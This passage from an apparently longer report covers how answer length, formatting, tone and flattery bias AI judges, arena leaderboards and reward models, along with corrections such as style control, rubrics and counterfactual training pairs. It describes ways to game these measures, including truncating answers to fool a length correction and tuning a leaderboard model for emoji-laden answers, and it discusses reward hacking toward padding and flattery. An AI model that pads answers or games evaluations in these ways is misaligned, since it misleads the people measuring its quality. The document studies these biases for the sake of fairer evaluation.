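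Suppose A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, A's answers are one unit longer, and γ is 0.3. A win rate of 60 percent corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.105, and σ(0.105) is 0.526, so A's adjusted win rate is about 53 percent.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length term to its scoring. The new formula also allows for how hard each instruction is and gives each additional word less weight than the one before.

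To see how easily length could inflate a score, they asked the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows some of the win rates against the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo with no instruction about length.

| Model | Scoring | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
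| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Under the original scoring, Claude 2.1 could easily outscore a normally prompted GPT-4 when asked to give more detail. With length control, the same request only brings it level with GPT-4. Detailed answers may deserve some of their remaining advantage, since a model that tries to be very concise can leave out something useful.

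The adjustment also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places in the ranking and three open models trained using the PairRM reward model down eight places each. Across 38 models, the correlation with Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length, so the higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval's preference for length moved closer to that of human voters without necessarily disappearing.

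### Style control on arena leaderboards

Later in 2024, LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena (then called Chatbot Arena, and later LMArena), applied the same idea to human votes. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a formula with terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. The formula divides each difference between answers A and B by their total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalises the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

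Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of length on the normalised scale would therefore raise the chance of winning against an equally strong model from 50 to 56 percent. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists more than tripled to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies a similar adjustment to votes from users of the company's chat application, controlling for length, formatting and loading time. In the unadjusted votes, answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent.

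| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Showdown, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Showdown, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

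These are large changes for a correction that needs no new labels. LMArena has published its ranking code, so anyone with similar votes can make the same adjustment. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site was still using style control in 2026.

The weights seem fairly steady over time but not across tasks. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found little change in them between April and July 2025. But the following month, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It switched its search leaderboard back to the unadjusted formula while it studied the difference. A developer who borrows γ from another dataset could easily correct by the wrong amount.

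### When the adjustment removes real quality

The formula can't tell padding from useful detail. If an extra unit of length adds b to the log-odds by itself, and usually comes with content that adds k, the votes will yield

γ = b + k.

Suppose b is 0.1 and k is 0.2 in the example at the start of this section. The fitted γ is then 0.3, and the adjusted win rate is 53 percent. Subtracting only the 0.1 that comes from length itself would give σ(0.305), or 58 percent. Style control therefore removes five percentage points that A earned with better content. Simple comparisons of neat and untidy essays have the same problem.

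LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of reasoning questions, where a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. It said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Scale AI's control for loading time has the same weakness. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and the company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with deeper thought. But models that reason before answering spend that time computing, and in Scale AI's data they beat the non-reasoning versions of the same models on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Part of that drop may come from penalising better answers, though most prompts were too easy for reasoning to help much.

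The adjustment also needs both short and long answers from each model. In the worked example, A's answers were always one unit longer than B's, so votes between the two couldn't show how much of A's lead came from length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers when lengths vary too little. However, asking a model to be brief may also remove content.

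### Features that the formula misses

Dubois and colleagues found a way to game their own length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, sparing those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The formula treated the losses as an effect of shortness and predicted that the model would do well at full length. The truncated set of answers had a win rate of 3.7 percent under the original scoring, but 25.9 percent after length control. Penalising large length weights cut this to 12.2 percent and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

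Another correction averaged the win rate separately over answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. It was much easier to cheat, although it seems like a fair way to balance lengths. The truncated answers gained 40.8 percentage points.

A developer can also score well without this trick if voters like something the formula ignores. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

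The original style control didn't account for emoji or tone. Arena later had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added terms for tone and emoji to the formula. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time. With the new terms, Meta's experimental model and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that emoji and tone had raised the rankings of the models that fell.

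New ways of collecting votes can create new biases. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. The second term may again remove some real differences in quality, if a model from the same company continues the conversation more coherently.

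### Changing what the rater sees

A developer can remove bold text, headers and emoji before anyone compares the answers, instead of estimating the effect of formatting. *Judging the Judges* recommends putting answers into the same format for AI judges, but didn't test whether this improves their verdicts. It did find that, when the content was the same, four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57 percent for two human annotators.

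Deleting markup takes only a few lines of code, but some formatting is useful. A large table or a block of code may be hard to follow as plain text, so an answer could lose because the developer made it harder to read. Removing emoji and bold text but keeping the formatting of tables and code would avoid most of this problem.

One language model could rewrite both answers in the same style, which would keep them readable. This requires an extra model call per answer, and the rewriter might correct a mistake or introduce one. Wolfe's copyists added errors to school essays even though they only had to reproduce the words, so a developer should check a sample of rewritten answers against the originals. Sharing a rewriter should also make both answers similarly familiar to an AI judge, which may reduce its bias toward text in its own style.

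Developers also have to decide which version to give the reward model. If labellers compare plain answers but the reward model trains on the formatted originals, it can still learn to reward lists, because answers with good content may also have more lists. If the reward model gets only plain text, both in training and when it scores new answers, formatting can't affect the reward. Developers would then have to teach the language model good formatting in some other way.

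The simplest way to match lengths is to keep only pairs whose answers are similar in length. A reward model can't learn from the remaining labels that longer is better, but it also can't learn that padding is bad. This filter also removes many comparisons between a thorough answer and a superficial one, which are among the most useful. Asking both models for, say, 200 words would discard fewer labels, although some questions need 20 words and others 2,000.

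Developers could test whether any of these changes is worthwhile by using questions with verifiable answers. They could show the original responses to a randomly chosen half of the labellers and the altered responses to the rest, then compare how often each group chooses the correct one.

### Changing how AI judges decide

*Judging the Judges* compares several ways of asking an AI judge for a verdict. It used five judges from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may respond differently. Each judge assessed 400 pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, where the right verdict is the one people gave, which could be a tie. Each also assessed about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal.

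The researcher asked each judge for a verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. With the rubric, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The percentages below are averages over the five judges.

| Procedure | Calls per verdict | Agreement on MT-Bench | Correct on LLMBar |
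|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Swapped order | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three combined | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. One answer is always better in that benchmark, so every tie counts as a mistake. Someone collecting training labels could discard the ties, losing data instead of accuracy. Swapping barely changed the measured preference for formatted text, since a judge biased toward bold text will choose it in both orders.

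Step-by-step reasoning looks like the best choice for misleading pairs, and its only drawback is a longer reply. But more than half of the average gain comes from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 74 to 87 percent. The other four gained 2.5 points on average.

The combined procedure produced the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5 to 71 percent, the highest of any judge, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose more, from 58 to 69.5 percent, but each verdict cost about 15 times as much.

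A judge's agreement with people can improve without its bias towards formatting falling. *Judging the Judges* measures this bias as the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the formatted version minus the share in which it prefers the plain one. A revision of the paper added pairs that show the plain version first, so position doesn't explain the scores below. With the combined procedure, Claude Sonnet 4's bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 even though its agreement with people improved by 11.5 points. The people who labelled MT-Bench may like formatting too, and agreement with them can't reveal a preference they share with the judge.

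Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias most consistently, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A bias of 0.60 is still large, since a judge with that bias that never declared a tie would choose the formatted version 80 percent of the time. No procedure reduced the preference for padding in every judge that had it.

The rubric did not significantly improve any judge's agreement with people, and it lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points. One possible reason is that the judges, like NIH's grant reviewers, gave their verdicts separately and could ignore their own scores. It would be easy to try calculating the verdict from the scores with a fixed formula, but that wouldn't help if formatting had already influenced the accuracy score.

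In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested separate scores more directly. They asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately improved the language models' judgments, particularly of accuracy. It did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments, which fits the halo effect among Hosking's crowdworkers.

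### Instructions for human labellers

Labelling projects routinely give raters written guidelines, but when every rater gets the same ones, it is hard to tell how much they reduce presentation effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters who had passed a test for AI work and required them to write explanations. Either precaution may be why these raters disliked padding, but the study had no comparison group working under ordinary conditions, so neither is certain to be the cause.

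Instructions can also make labellers' bias worse. Bharadwaj asked people to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses". This wording implies that formatting should count, so it may have contributed to their strong preference for answers with lists and other structure.

Explanations make labels more expensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues expected each comparison to take three to four minutes, more than twice as long as Hosking's crowdworkers took when they only gave overall scores. For the same money, a developer could get at least two quick labels for each careful one, but the extra labels wouldn't remove a preference for confident prose that labellers share.

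Warning labellers about padding would cost almost nothing, and developers could test it simply by warning a random half of their labellers and showing all of them pairs of answers in which one is a padded copy of the other. If the warning cut the share of judgments favouring the padded answer from 60 to 50 percent, a trial with about 400 independent judgments in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The same design could test training like that given to Russell and Tao's essay raters.

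The trial should also include pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, because people who have just heard about padding might mark down every long answer. *Judging the Judges* ran this check on AI judges by cutting full answers to about 40 percent of their length. The judges, including those that liked padding, preferred the complete version 88 to 100 percent of the time.

### Correcting the reward model

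Developers can also leave the labels as they are and add training examples that discourage a reward model from relying on form. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary arena examples to limit how much the new pairs distorted the training data.

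The table shows how often the reward model disagreed with the majority of human raters before and after this training. The first three rows give only the change.

| Feature | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | | | −22.8 |
| Jargon | | | −17.1 |
| Length | | | −3.4 |
| Structure | 12.6% | 17.3% | +4.7 |
| Flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% | +3.8 |

The training cut average disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and hardly changed scores on a general test of reward models. It worked well for jargon and vagueness, which the original models favoured far more than people did, but helped little with length, the feature developers have worried about most.

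The correction went too far for structure and flattery. The original reward model already favoured structure about as much as people did, and favoured flattery less than they did. But every new pair had the feature in the rejected answer, so training could only reduce the model's preference for it. It would be better to measure people's preferences first and add such pairs only for features the reward model overvalues. Bharadwaj and colleagues had already collected the human judgments needed to do this.

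Labelling some pairs as ties could teach a reward model to ignore a feature instead of penalizing it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since both are now irrelevant. If one of them has bullet points, the reward model should learn that bullet points don't make an irrelevant answer better. But it could still use bullet points to choose between two relevant answers, and those comparisons matter most in training. Labelling a relevant answer and a bulleted version of it as a tie would address this, provided the bullet points don't make the answer more useful.

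The same method also trains the reward model to respond to the qualities that should count. It creates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one such quality, either by improving a rejected answer or by damaging a chosen one. Changing only that quality is difficult, because a language model asked to make an answer more complete will usually make it longer as well.

Dubois and colleagues describe earlier work that tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model by training it to predict an answer's length alongside its reward. This method resembles style control and can remove real quality in the same way.

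Some newer methods target several biases, but some of the evidence for them comes from rather artificial tests. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on data that included 1,727 examples designed to encourage flattery, then counted how often its answers contained the phrase "Yes, you are right." Its corrected reward models made the phrase less common. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also planted a flattering phrase in its training data. Of the reward models it tested, a standard one was generally the least accurate on ordinary examples, particularly when much of the data contained the phrase. Padding is harder to isolate than a fixed phrase because it takes many forms and often appears alongside useful content.

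A reward model that looks neutral in a test may still push a language model towards a style during training, as seems to have happened with lists in Zhang's experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models. To learn whether the correction works, a developer would have to train one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare the length, formatting and accuracy of their answers.
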